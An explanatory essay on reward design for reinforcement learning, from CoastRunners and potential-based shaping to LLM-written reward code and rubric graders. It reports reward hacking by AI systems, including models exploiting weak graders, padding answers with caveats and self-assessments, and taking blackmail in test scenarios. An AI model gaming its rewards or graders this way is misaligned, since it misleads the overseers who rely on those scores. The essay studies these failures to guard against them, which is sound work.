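An agent can earn a high total reward without doing what its designers intended. In a well-known example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

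A simplified example shows why. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing, which takes 100 steps, or a reward of 1 every 5 steps for circling forever. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%.

Finishing: 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7

Circling: 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4

Circling is worth about five times as much, so an agent that learns well will circle. Ending every race after 100 steps wouldn't help, because the boat would still collect about 12.3 in the lagoon.

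The designer could raise the prize for finishing, but it would have to exceed 53. Changing the discount makes things worse. At 0.9, finishing is worth 0.0003 and circling 1.4. At 0.999, finishing is worth 9.0 and circling 199. The discount determines which outcomes matter, but it is easy to overlook because designers often treat it as a technical setting. Knox calculates that, in a car that makes ten decisions a second, a discount of 0.99 reduces a reward to a tenth of its value in 23 seconds, so a crash a minute away would count for very little.

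### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

The designer could instead remove the target points and reward only finishing, so that circling would earn nothing. But the boat might reach the finish too rarely to learn from it, as with winning in Dota. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes CoastRunners' target points as shaping that changed which policy was best.

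In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add guidance without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. The agent is paid for gaining potential and charged for losing it, so it can't profit from going round in a loop.

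For the boat, let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the finish, divided by 10. It is −10 at the start and 0 at the finish. From the start, a step forward earns 0.99 × (−9.9) + 10 = 0.199, waiting earns 0.1, and a step backwards earns 0.001, so the boat now gets useful feedback from its first move.

The best policy stays the same because the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the same total for every policy. After discounting, the potential that the boat gains on arriving in a state cancels the potential it gives up on leaving, so only the first and last potentials remain. The last one disappears, either because the finish has a potential of 0 or because the discount shrinks it to nothing in an attempt that never ends. This leaves −γΦ(start), which is 9.9. Finishing is now worth 13.6 and circling without target points is worth 9.9, so the gap is still 3.7.

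The same cancellation would also leave a bad objective unchanged. If the designer left the target points in, finishing would be worth 13.6 and circling 29.3, so the boat would still circle.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus safely there, but can't rely on it elsewhere.

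The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a real learner may not find that policy. A bad potential can send the boat the wrong way for a long time. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, according to *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state, which a neural network does not do.

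Designers don't seem to use the method much. Of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox and his colleagues examined in detail, none used a recognised safe method or kept the shaping rewards separate from the true ones, and only two acknowledged the shaping.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the objective unchanged. Designers would like to know whether a reward that differs from the objective, but is simpler or easier to measure, could also be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a discouraging answer in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

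They call a proxy hackable if it scores one policy higher than another while the true reward scores them the other way round. Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random. On that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The theorem holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. If two reward rules weight these visits in truly different ways, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. Such a change is always available when policies can randomise, because their behaviour can then be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. The theorem therefore needs a continuous range of policies.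 With a finite list, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever ranking two policies in the opposite order.

The best policy under a hackable proxy can still be the one the designer wants. Suppose that the boat still gets 10 for finishing but only 0.01 for each target, and that the designer cares only about finishing. A boat that takes 600 steps to finish is worth 0.02 under both rules. A boat that circles for ever is worth nothing to the designer but 0.19 under the proxy. The two rules rank these boats in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. But the proxy's best policy is still to finish as fast as possible, which is worth 3.7, because a single step's delay loses more than a target adds.

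The definition counts every disagreement equally, however small it is and however bad both policies are. A disagreement causes trouble when it involves policies that training reaches. In this example, circling scores higher than finishing once the reward per target exceeds about 0.19. Below that, the proxy is a problem only if the boat discovers the lagoon first and never reaches the finish. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but the designer can still examine the policies that score highest.

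### Looking at the trained policy

The last step in the procedure is to watch what the trained policy does, and this often reveals a problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mostly compares ways of automating reward design, but it also tests the hand-written rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward. Two of the paper's authors watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also scripted two policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward on tasks meant to produce walking or crawling.

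Watching has limits as well. Force, for example, is hard to see on video. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The two raters also agreed much more on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

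### Language models in the stakeholders' place

All of this takes time from the people whose objectives the reward is supposed to express. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method that can run without their participation. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. In a scripted conversation, they list objectives that people might have, drop those that the system's data can't measure and write a short program to compute each of the others. They also guess the range of values each measure could take.

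The method then invents attempts by picking values from those ranges. For a pandemic policy, it might compare a strict lockdown that leaves few people critically ill with a looser one that leaves more. Each pair differs in at most two measures, which should make it easier to judge, and the method picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights still under consideration. A person could choose between the two attempts, but in the version its designers consider ready to use, a language model chooses, guided by a written description of the objectives.

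Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward rules for each. They measured how closely the new rule's ranking of 500 simulated attempts matched the hidden rule's, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one insulin rule, the method scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. The method also did better in most of the other comparisons, but worse on one of the traffic rules.

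The gain seems to come from breaking the job into comparisons. The direct approach scored only 0.21 on that insulin rule, even when the researchers gave it a more detailed description than a real stakeholder could supply, based on the hidden rule's own code.

These scores have two limitations. First, the 500 attempts came from systems training on the hidden rule, so they may not include the odd behaviour that a system would find if it trained on the new rule. Second, no human stakeholders took part. Language models wrote the descriptions from the hidden rules, in a form that the researchers thought a careful person could produce. The researchers say they don't know whether people can reason about imagined attempts that may be physically impossible, or what kind of description people can or should provide.

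Real stakeholders contribute information that a model can only guess at unless somebody writes it down. A nurse might know that patients skip doses at weekends, or a shop owner that one customer's parcels always contain glass. Stakeholders also settle questions that have no correct answer. One of the two hidden insulin rules prioritises the patient's health risks, and the other prioritises the cost of treatment and the risk of death. Both fit the instruction to give insulin to a patient with diabetes. A pair of language models can explain the choice clearly and even choose one of the rules, but the patient and whoever pays for the treatment will not have agreed to that decision.

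## Having a language model write the reward code

In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model do most of the trial and error of reward design. Their system, Eureka, writes rewards as short programs, trains a simulated robot with each one and revises the most successful. Later systems kept this loop but changed who or what chooses the best program.

### How Eureka works

Eureka starts from a short task description and the source code of the simulated environment. A script cuts the code down to the parts that define what the robot can observe and do. GPT-4, the language model in most of the experiments, reads both, along with general advice on writing rewards. It gets no sample rewards and no hints about the particular task. Each round then has five steps:

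1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy with each program that runs.
3. A fitness function, F, which people wrote, scores each policy.
4. Software turns the winning program's training record into text. The text lists F and the value of every component of the reward at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the winning program and its record, then writes 16 revised versions.

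A search lasts five rounds and tries up to 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task.

Writing 16 programs at once protects against bugs. If each program had only a 50% chance of running, all 16 would fail about once in 65,000 rounds. In the experiments, the first round produced at least one working program for every task.

The training record helps because a single score doesn't show why a policy failed. Suppose a robot hand must turn an object, and the reward has one component for rotation and another for keeping the fingertips close to the object. If the fingertip component quickly reaches its maximum while the rotation component stays near zero, the hand is probably just holding the object. GPT-4 can then reduce the fingertip weight, change the formula or add a new component. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and left only the score F, average performance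 on the nine tasks in this test fell by 28.6%.

### The comparison with experts

The full test covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks used a pair of robot hands, for example to pass an object across or turn a cup. The main comparison was with the original rewards, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks.

Eureka did at least about as well as the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's summary describes the 83% as tasks on which Eureka outperformed the experts, so the figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52% after normalisation. For the nine tasks, the normalised score was

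(Eureka − F alone) / |expert − F alone|,

where each term is the result of training with that reward. If training on F alone produced a running speed of 2, the expert reward 6 and Eureka 8, Eureka would score 1.5.

The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka had the advantage of choosing its programs by their scores on F, the same measure used in the comparison, while the expert rewards stayed fixed. Eureka's first-round programs were worse on average than the expert rewards and overtook them only after revision. The result is therefore good evidence that writing and testing many programs works, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands rewards better than an expert does.

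Most of the winning programs correlated only weakly with the expert rewards, and a few correlated negatively but still performed much better than the expert rewards. This suggests Eureka found options the experts had missed. It also means a person can't easily check a program by comparing it with what an expert would have written.

### What people still supplied

People supplied the simulator, the task description, the learning algorithm and its settings. For the best-known demonstration, in which a simulated hand spins a pen, they also split the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, and then to move it through the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the whole sequence from the start couldn't complete one spin.

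Their most important contribution was F. For the two-handed tasks, F was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and success was too rare for F to work as a training reward. Eureka therefore used F to choose between trained policies, while GPT-4 wrote the more detailed reward for training them.

Anything that F leaves out can go wrong unnoticed. In tests by Lee and colleagues, for example, a Eureka reward led the humanoid to throw its package.

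In one experiment, Ma and colleagues also gave people a larger part by replacing Eureka's first round with an expert's reward. On every task they tried, the resulting reward was better than both the expert's and the one Eureka produced unaided, even where the expert's was poor. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The hunger-and-thirst experiment by Booth and colleagues suggests the same.

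In another experiment, a person watched a humanoid learning to run and described in words what to change. These comments replaced the automatic record and F. Twenty people new to the project then compared a video of this humanoid with a video of Eureka's best automatic result. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which ran slightly slower but looked safer and more stable. This was only one task, but it shows that choosing a policy by speed can lead to one that people like less.

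### Letting people pick the winner

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) based the whole search in *REvolve* on human judgement. They argue that anyone who can write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. This claim seems too strong for a task like opening a door, where success is easy to define but rare at first. It is more convincing for driving, since people recognise good driving more easily than they can define it.

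The REvolve system has GPT-4 write 16 reward programs per round, and ten people then judge the policies trained with them. Each person watches 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, picks the better one in each pair and ticks boxes for what was good or needed work. The Elo system, best known for rating chess players, turns these choices into scores. GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it revises a program.

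REvolve also searches more widely than Eureka, which keeps only the best program from each round. REvolve keeps 13 groups of programs and adds a new program to a group if it scores at least the group's average. GPT-4 writes each new program by changing one component of an existing program or combining components from two. If one program produces smooth but slow driving, GPT-4 can therefore combine its smoothness term with components from a program that produces faster driving.

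Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. A new group of people compared the final policies. In the driving test, REvolve had an Elo rating of 1575, just below a human driver at 1586. Eureka with human feedback scored 1499, the original automatic Eureka 1411 and an expert-written reward 1397. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

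Both changes seem to have helped. Across the three tasks, replacing an automatic fitness function with human feedback added 46 to 123 points, while replacing Eureka's search with REvolve's added 29 to 118. These figures are rough because each search ran with only two random seeds.

Human feedback also improved scores on the hand-written fitness functions, even though the automatic versions had optimised those scores directly. The comments probably gave GPT-4 information that the functions lacked, especially for the humanoid and the robot hand, where those functions measured little more than speed.

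A further driving test shows that such a function can be misleading. Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's best reward to train a new policy in heavier traffic. The policy scored 0.68 on the fitness function, not far below the human driver's 0.75, but its episodes lasted only 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

### Letting the model define success

Eureka and REvolve need people to say, in code or by choosing videos, which policy is better. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed that requirement in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a written description of the robot and a one-sentence objective, such as making a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible.

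A language model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each. The model then considers what good behaviour would look like, proposes a measurement, and writes one program to compute it and another to rank the policies. It repeats this process to produce three analysers, each with its own measurement. Every analyser votes for a policy, and the majority decides which reward program the model revises. The analysers stay the same for the rest of the search.

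Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches on each of five tasks. They trained new policies with each final reward, using random seeds that the search had not used, and scored the policies with metrics they had written. The table compares the results with those from the reward supplied with each task. The last column comes from a version of LEARN-Opt that used the same human-written metrics to choose its winning rewards.

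| Task and human metric | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | Average run with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
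| Pole balancing: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |

Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt and Eureka with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the average run of each did worse than the original reward on every task. They also tried LEARN-Opt with several other models, and with almost all of them the average run also did worse than the original rewards. They conclude that users should run the search many times and keep the best result.

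Ten searches of five rounds, with eight programs per round, require about 400 training runs. The user also has to know which of the ten results is best. Cardenoso and Caarls identified it with the human metrics that LEARN-Opt was designed to do without. A user without such a metric could use the analysers to choose again, but the best-of-ten figures don't show how well that would work.

Restoring the human metrics during the search helped most with the four-legged robot and the quadcopter. For the four-legged robot, the standard deviation between runs also fell from 2.50 to 0.41. These results suggest that the model's own measurements sometimes misdirected the search, although they did slightly better than the human metric on pole balancing.

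LEARN-Opt also depended on people for its information. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote the robot descriptions from existing documentation and the environments' source code. These descriptions sometimes gave the goal in more detail than the one-sentence objective did. In the pole-balancing description, for example, they specified that the pole should stay at an angle of zero.

### Judging behaviour against the instruction

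LEARN-Opt's analysers compute measurements from numerical records. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent, which also uses images of the robot.

GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks. The package task had seven, including walking behind the package, placing both hands on it and pushing it forward. GPT-5 then writes several reward programs with components for these subtasks. After training, it examines images from each policy's attempts, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. The policy with the highest average score wins the round. GPT-5 can then reword one subtask, and it revises the reward to address the failures it found.

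When the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso, GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5. It revised the reward program to multiply the forward-motion reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing the package forward earned much less without contact from both hands. With contact scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the humanoid would keep a tenth of the forward-motion reward, whereas averaging the scores would let it keep 45%.

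A robot arm learning to plug in a charger carried it to the socket and hovered there, because hovering already earned most of the available reward and moving the last centimetre added little. GPT-5 changed the subtask from aligning the plug to making gentle contact with the socket, and added a reward that rose steeply over the last centimetre. The Reward Design Agent was the only system in the study that learned the task.

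Across 12 tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent's policies scored 0.95 for following the instruction and succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 0.87 and 87% for Eureka and 0.68 and 74% for hand-written rewards. On four longer humanoid tasks, its lead over Eureka in instruction-following was larger (0.70 to 0.47), but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. Lee and colleagues present better instruction-following, rather than more frequent success, as their main contribution.

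Most of the improvement came from analysing images of the behaviour. In tests on the charger and package tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised the score only to 0.84, but increased the success rate from 83% to 100%.

The system still failed in some cases, such as a basketball task where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. GPT-5 misses fine visual details, and the system depends on trying several reward programs per round. With one program per round instead of eight, the success rate on the charger and package tasks fell from 100% to 20%.

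### When the rule and the judge share a mistake

A language model writes the reward in all these systems. They differ in who judges the resulting policy, which affects which mistakes can go unnoticed.

| System | Who writes the reward rule | Who judges the policy | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Model | A metric written by people | Bad behaviour that the metric doesn't measure, such as throwing the package |
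| REvolve | Model | People comparing videos | Problems that short videos rarely show, such as occasional crashes or excessive force |
| LEARN-Opt and the Reward Design Agent | Model | Model | A misreading of the instruction that affects both the rule and the judge |

Suppose the online shop gives customers two-hour delivery slots, and its owner asks a language model to write a reward for vans that arrive on time. The owner means within the slot, but the model interprets "on time" as "not late" and writes a reward that penalises only arrivals after the slot ends. The scheduling system trained on this reward learns to send vans an hour early, when many customers are out. The same language model then measures the share of parcels that arrive before the slot ends and reports 99%.

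More searching won't correct this, because it will find rewards that score even better on the wrong measure. A vote among several analysers may not help either. Suppose three analysers choose between two policies, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If they are always wrong together because they misread the instruction in the same way, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. LEARN-Opt's analysers come from the same model and the same description, so they probably share some mistakes.

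Language models sometimes misread reward-design tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined rewards that a model wrote in one try for small puzzle worlds. One of the two main causes of failure was that the model misunderstood the task or the code. The other was "reward flooding", a name that suggests intermediate rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. When the model received diagnostics from training and a list of common failures, success on one puzzle rose from 2.3% to 97.6%. Repeated attempts can therefore correct a misreading if something outside the model's own interpretation reveals it.

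In the Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 sees some evidence from outside the reward program, namely the original instruction, images of the behaviour and a success test that people wrote. But it also sees the reward program and the value of each component, and it is prompted to use those values as evidence. It gave the charger robot full marks for lifting partly because the lifting reward had risen from 0.012 to about 0.47. If that component had measured the wrong thing, its value could have risen in the same way, and GPT-5 could have detected the problem only from the images.

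The list of subtasks creates a similar risk. GPT-5 writes the list, bases the reward on it and scores the policy against it. If GPT-5 leaves out a requirement, that requirement may not have its own reward component or score.

The GPT-4.1 ratings in the final comparison are a more independent check, since that model received only the video and the instruction. But both models come from OpenAI and may interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The study doesn't include human ratings to check GPT-4.1's ratings against.

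### What a person can check

The easiest check is to read the model's definition of success before training on it. The definition can be short. LEARN-Opt's main experiments used only three measurements per search, and the Reward Design Agent had seven subtasks for the package. The shop owner could spot the mistake about delivery slots in one sentence of plain English. The reward program is harder to assess, since the first one for the package had 12 weighted components.

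People can also watch the winning policies. REvolve's ten judges compared 200 pairs of videos per round, about four hours of footage. Training each round's driving policies took 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. A designer who only wanted to check a model's choices could watch far fewer videos, perhaps a few attempts by each round's winner.

To test the model as a judge, a person could compare 20 randomly chosen pairs of policies without seeing the model's scores. The pairs should come from policies that scored well, because the search will choose among those. If the person and the model agree on all 20, the designer can be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than about 14% of similar pairs.

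These checks will be harder to afford when each training run is expensive. In *Search-Based Reward Function Optimization for LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 thesis by Ahmadi, the language model Kimi K2 writes candidate rewards for training other language models to reason. Software validates and screens the candidates. A person could read a sample of the reasoning from models trained with the best candidates, but this would take longer than watching a robot push a box.

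Some failures are hard to see in any sample, so the designer should also withhold at least one measurement from the search. The human-written success test for the package was part of the code that GPT-5 read, and GPT-5 was prompted to maximise success. The designer could keep a measurement of the greatest force on the package out of the prompts and use it only on the finished policy. This could reveal a humanoid that pushes with both hands but crushes the contents.

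## Having a language model grade against a written standard

Reward code works when software can measure what people care about, such as a robot's speed or the distance between a plug and a socket. It is little help in judging whether medical advice is sound or a refusal is polite. For these judgements, developers describe a good answer in writing and have a language model grade each answer against the description. Barber and Denain give such a model, alongside unit tests, as a typical grader in current training. The model makes hundreds of thousands of judgements from a few pages written by people, so the results of training depend heavily on how closely those judgements match what the writers meant.

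### Constitutional AI

Anthropic researchers tried an early version of this arrangement on harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. People wrote 16 principles for comparing answers. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. People also wrote some worked examples of the labelling task. The rest went as follows:

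1. The researchers collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a language model the others.
2. A model answered each prompt, criticised its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model gave two answers to each prompt. Another model read both, along with one randomly chosen principle, and picked the better answer in a multiple-choice format. If it gave answer A a probability of 70%, the label was 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.
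4. The researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, and trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on both.

Written principles are easier to change than a set of human labels. In earlier work, crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers, which taught the assistant to dodge sensitive questions. Correcting that with human labels would have meant collecting new ones. When the assistant trained with written principles became too harsh or accusatory, Bai and colleagues reworded the principles, which seemed to help.

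Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the older assistant had learned from labels that rewarded evasion. When over-trained, the new assistant responded to most hostile prompts by telling people that they were valued and cared for, presumably because such phrases raised the score in almost any reply.

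### Written standards in current training

Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. It hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will handle unforeseen situations better, though it keeps a few fixed prohibitions where the stakes are highest. The constitution is Anthropic's final authority on how its model Claude should behave. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and both can be used to train later models.

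A written standard may help more when a model uses it to write answers than when it uses it to rank them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model took an unethical opportunity, such as blackmail, in three fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios, after a model had filtered out the transcripts with bad behaviour, only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. In another dataset, Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas and then rewrote its advice using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. These experiments used supervised training, not rewards, and the two datasets differ in several ways. But a grader can only choose among the answers a model already gives, which may be why filtering had so little effect.

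OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct route from text to reward. A judge model was given the company's safety policies and scored answers during the reinforcement learning of o1 and o3-mini. Because the full policies were long, the judge received detailed rules only for the relevant category, such as self-harm. The researchers hid the trained model's private reasoning from the judge, because rewarding that reasoning might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders accidentally scored such reasoning in part of the training of more recent OpenAI models.

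OpenAI's broader statement of intended behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), states that the company trains its models to align with the document's principles. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives people as the Spec's main audience and leaves out the training recipe. OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully match the text. Training can lag behind a revision, miss rare situations or produce the right answers for unintended reasons.

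### How a rubric becomes a score

A constitution covers every conversation. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually for a single prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. The grader reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and decides for each criterion whether it holds. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The score is

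(weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sizes of all weights).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for naming the right drug, 2 for giving the dose and −2 for recommending alcohol with it. Totals can range from −2 to 6, so an answer that only names the drug scores (4 + 2) / 8 = 0.75. The training algorithm then compares this score with those of other attempts at the same prompt, as it did with test results for the coding agent.

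This kind of grading can be cheap. In a small run, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, and the grader cost about $12 over 50 training steps. The average score on prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The 0.795 is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using those same prompts.

### The cautious wrong diagnosis

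Suppose a patient describes some symptoms, and the rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for stating uncertainty and 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets the other two criteria scores 6 of 11, one point more than an answer that gives only the correct diagnosis.

Each weight looks reasonable, since a doctor may well think the diagnosis matters more than either cautious statement. But the two cautious statements together outweigh the diagnosis. Suppose four of eight attempts give the correct diagnosis without the cautious statements, and the other four give a wrong diagnosis with both. The average score is 0.5, and the correct attempts score 0.045 below it while the wrong ones score 0.045 above, so training makes the wrong diagnosis more likely.

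Once all eight attempts include both cautious statements, they all get those 6 points, and only the diagnosis makes their scores differ. The harm therefore depends on what the model learns first, and caution is much easier to learn because the same two sentences earn 6 points for every patient, while the model has to work out each diagnosis separately. Even a model that later learns to diagnose well will probably keep the two sentences, including for patients whose illness is obvious. A model that games an honesty reward by adding caveats does much the same thing.

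The designer could add a gate, so that an answer with the wrong diagnosis scores 0 whatever else it contains, or could raise the weight of the diagnosis from 5 to 7.

| Answer | Original rubric | With a gate | Diagnosis worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing else | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Wrong, with both cautious statements | 0.55 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with both cautious statements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

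Both changes make the blunt correct answer score higher than the cautious wrong one. But with the gate, a wrong answer scores 0 whether it is cautious or confident, so caution earns the least when the model is most likely to be wrong, which is when the patient most needs it. Adding the cautious statements gains a model 5.4 points on average if it has a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.6 if it has a 10% chance.

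Even with the heavier weight, the same two sentences earn nearly half the marks for any patient. A wrong guess also scores no lower than admitting that the diagnosis is unclear, so the model maximizes its score by always guessing. A penalty for confident wrong diagnoses would help, but the grader would then have to decide what counts as confident.

Both repairs also make the score depend more on the grader's judgment of the diagnosis. A lenient grader might give credit for the right diagnosis to an answer that lists five possible diseases. With the gate, that mistake adds all 11 points to a cautious answer's score, up from 5.

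Some evidence suggests that gates are fragile. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write rubrics that would reproduce the choices of an existing reward model. The early rubrics had many gates and caps, which were easy to misapply. Later rubrics dropped most of them and matched the reward model better. But these rubrics covered general chat, where there is often no single fact to use as a gate.

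### How graders go wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers a grader's tendency to give higher scores to long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms, and a model can add a paragraph more easily than it can improve its diagnosis.

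Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a model's improvement came from the grader's mistakes. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to a sample of answers. The researchers checked the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

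When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the share of its credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker grader about as much as the original 7-billion-parameter model did.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. That figure is a share of all criteria, not just the newly credited ones, but it was still a poor guide to what happened during training.

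The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- Partial answers (36%). The criterion asks for several things and the grader accepts some of them. If the rubric asks for follow-up within two days and a reason for it, "see your doctor soon" might pass.
- Unstated content (35%). The grader infers a claim that the answer never makes, for example that a warning about chest pain implies advice to call an ambulance.
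- Loose matches (29%). The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim, such as naming a related disease.

Under the grading prompt, the models had to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, but their most common mistake was still to accept criteria that were only partly met. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better grader probably still makes these mistakes, but less often.

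A confident tone can also raise an answer's score. When Sodhi and colleagues extracted a rubric from a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubric favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident. It also rated concrete results highly, even those with minor errors. In a similar exercise with web pages, a reward model favoured good-looking pages even when their buttons were broken.

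An answer can sometimes satisfy a criterion through wording alone. A stock disclaimer can satisfy a safety criterion, and headings can satisfy one about clarity. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fooled the grader by writing long assessments of their own answers. That project's researchers responded by adding criteria against such self-assessments.

### Looking where graders disagree

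People can't read every answer. One way to choose which ones to read is to have a second grader score a sample and look for disagreements. In the diagnosis example, a doctor might read 50 answers that the training grader scored highly and a stronger model rejected. If most of them list several diseases, the criterion should require one leading diagnosis.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a version of this at OpenAI. The team was building a test of finished models, but the method would also suit a training reward. GPT-5 helped to write 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, and researchers reviewed them all. For each prompt, the team then wrote hypothetical answers, which people labelled as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with the rubric gave the same result. When it didn't, the team worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was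 wrong. Each fault needs a different fix, and rewriting a good rubric to match a wrong label would make the rubric worse.

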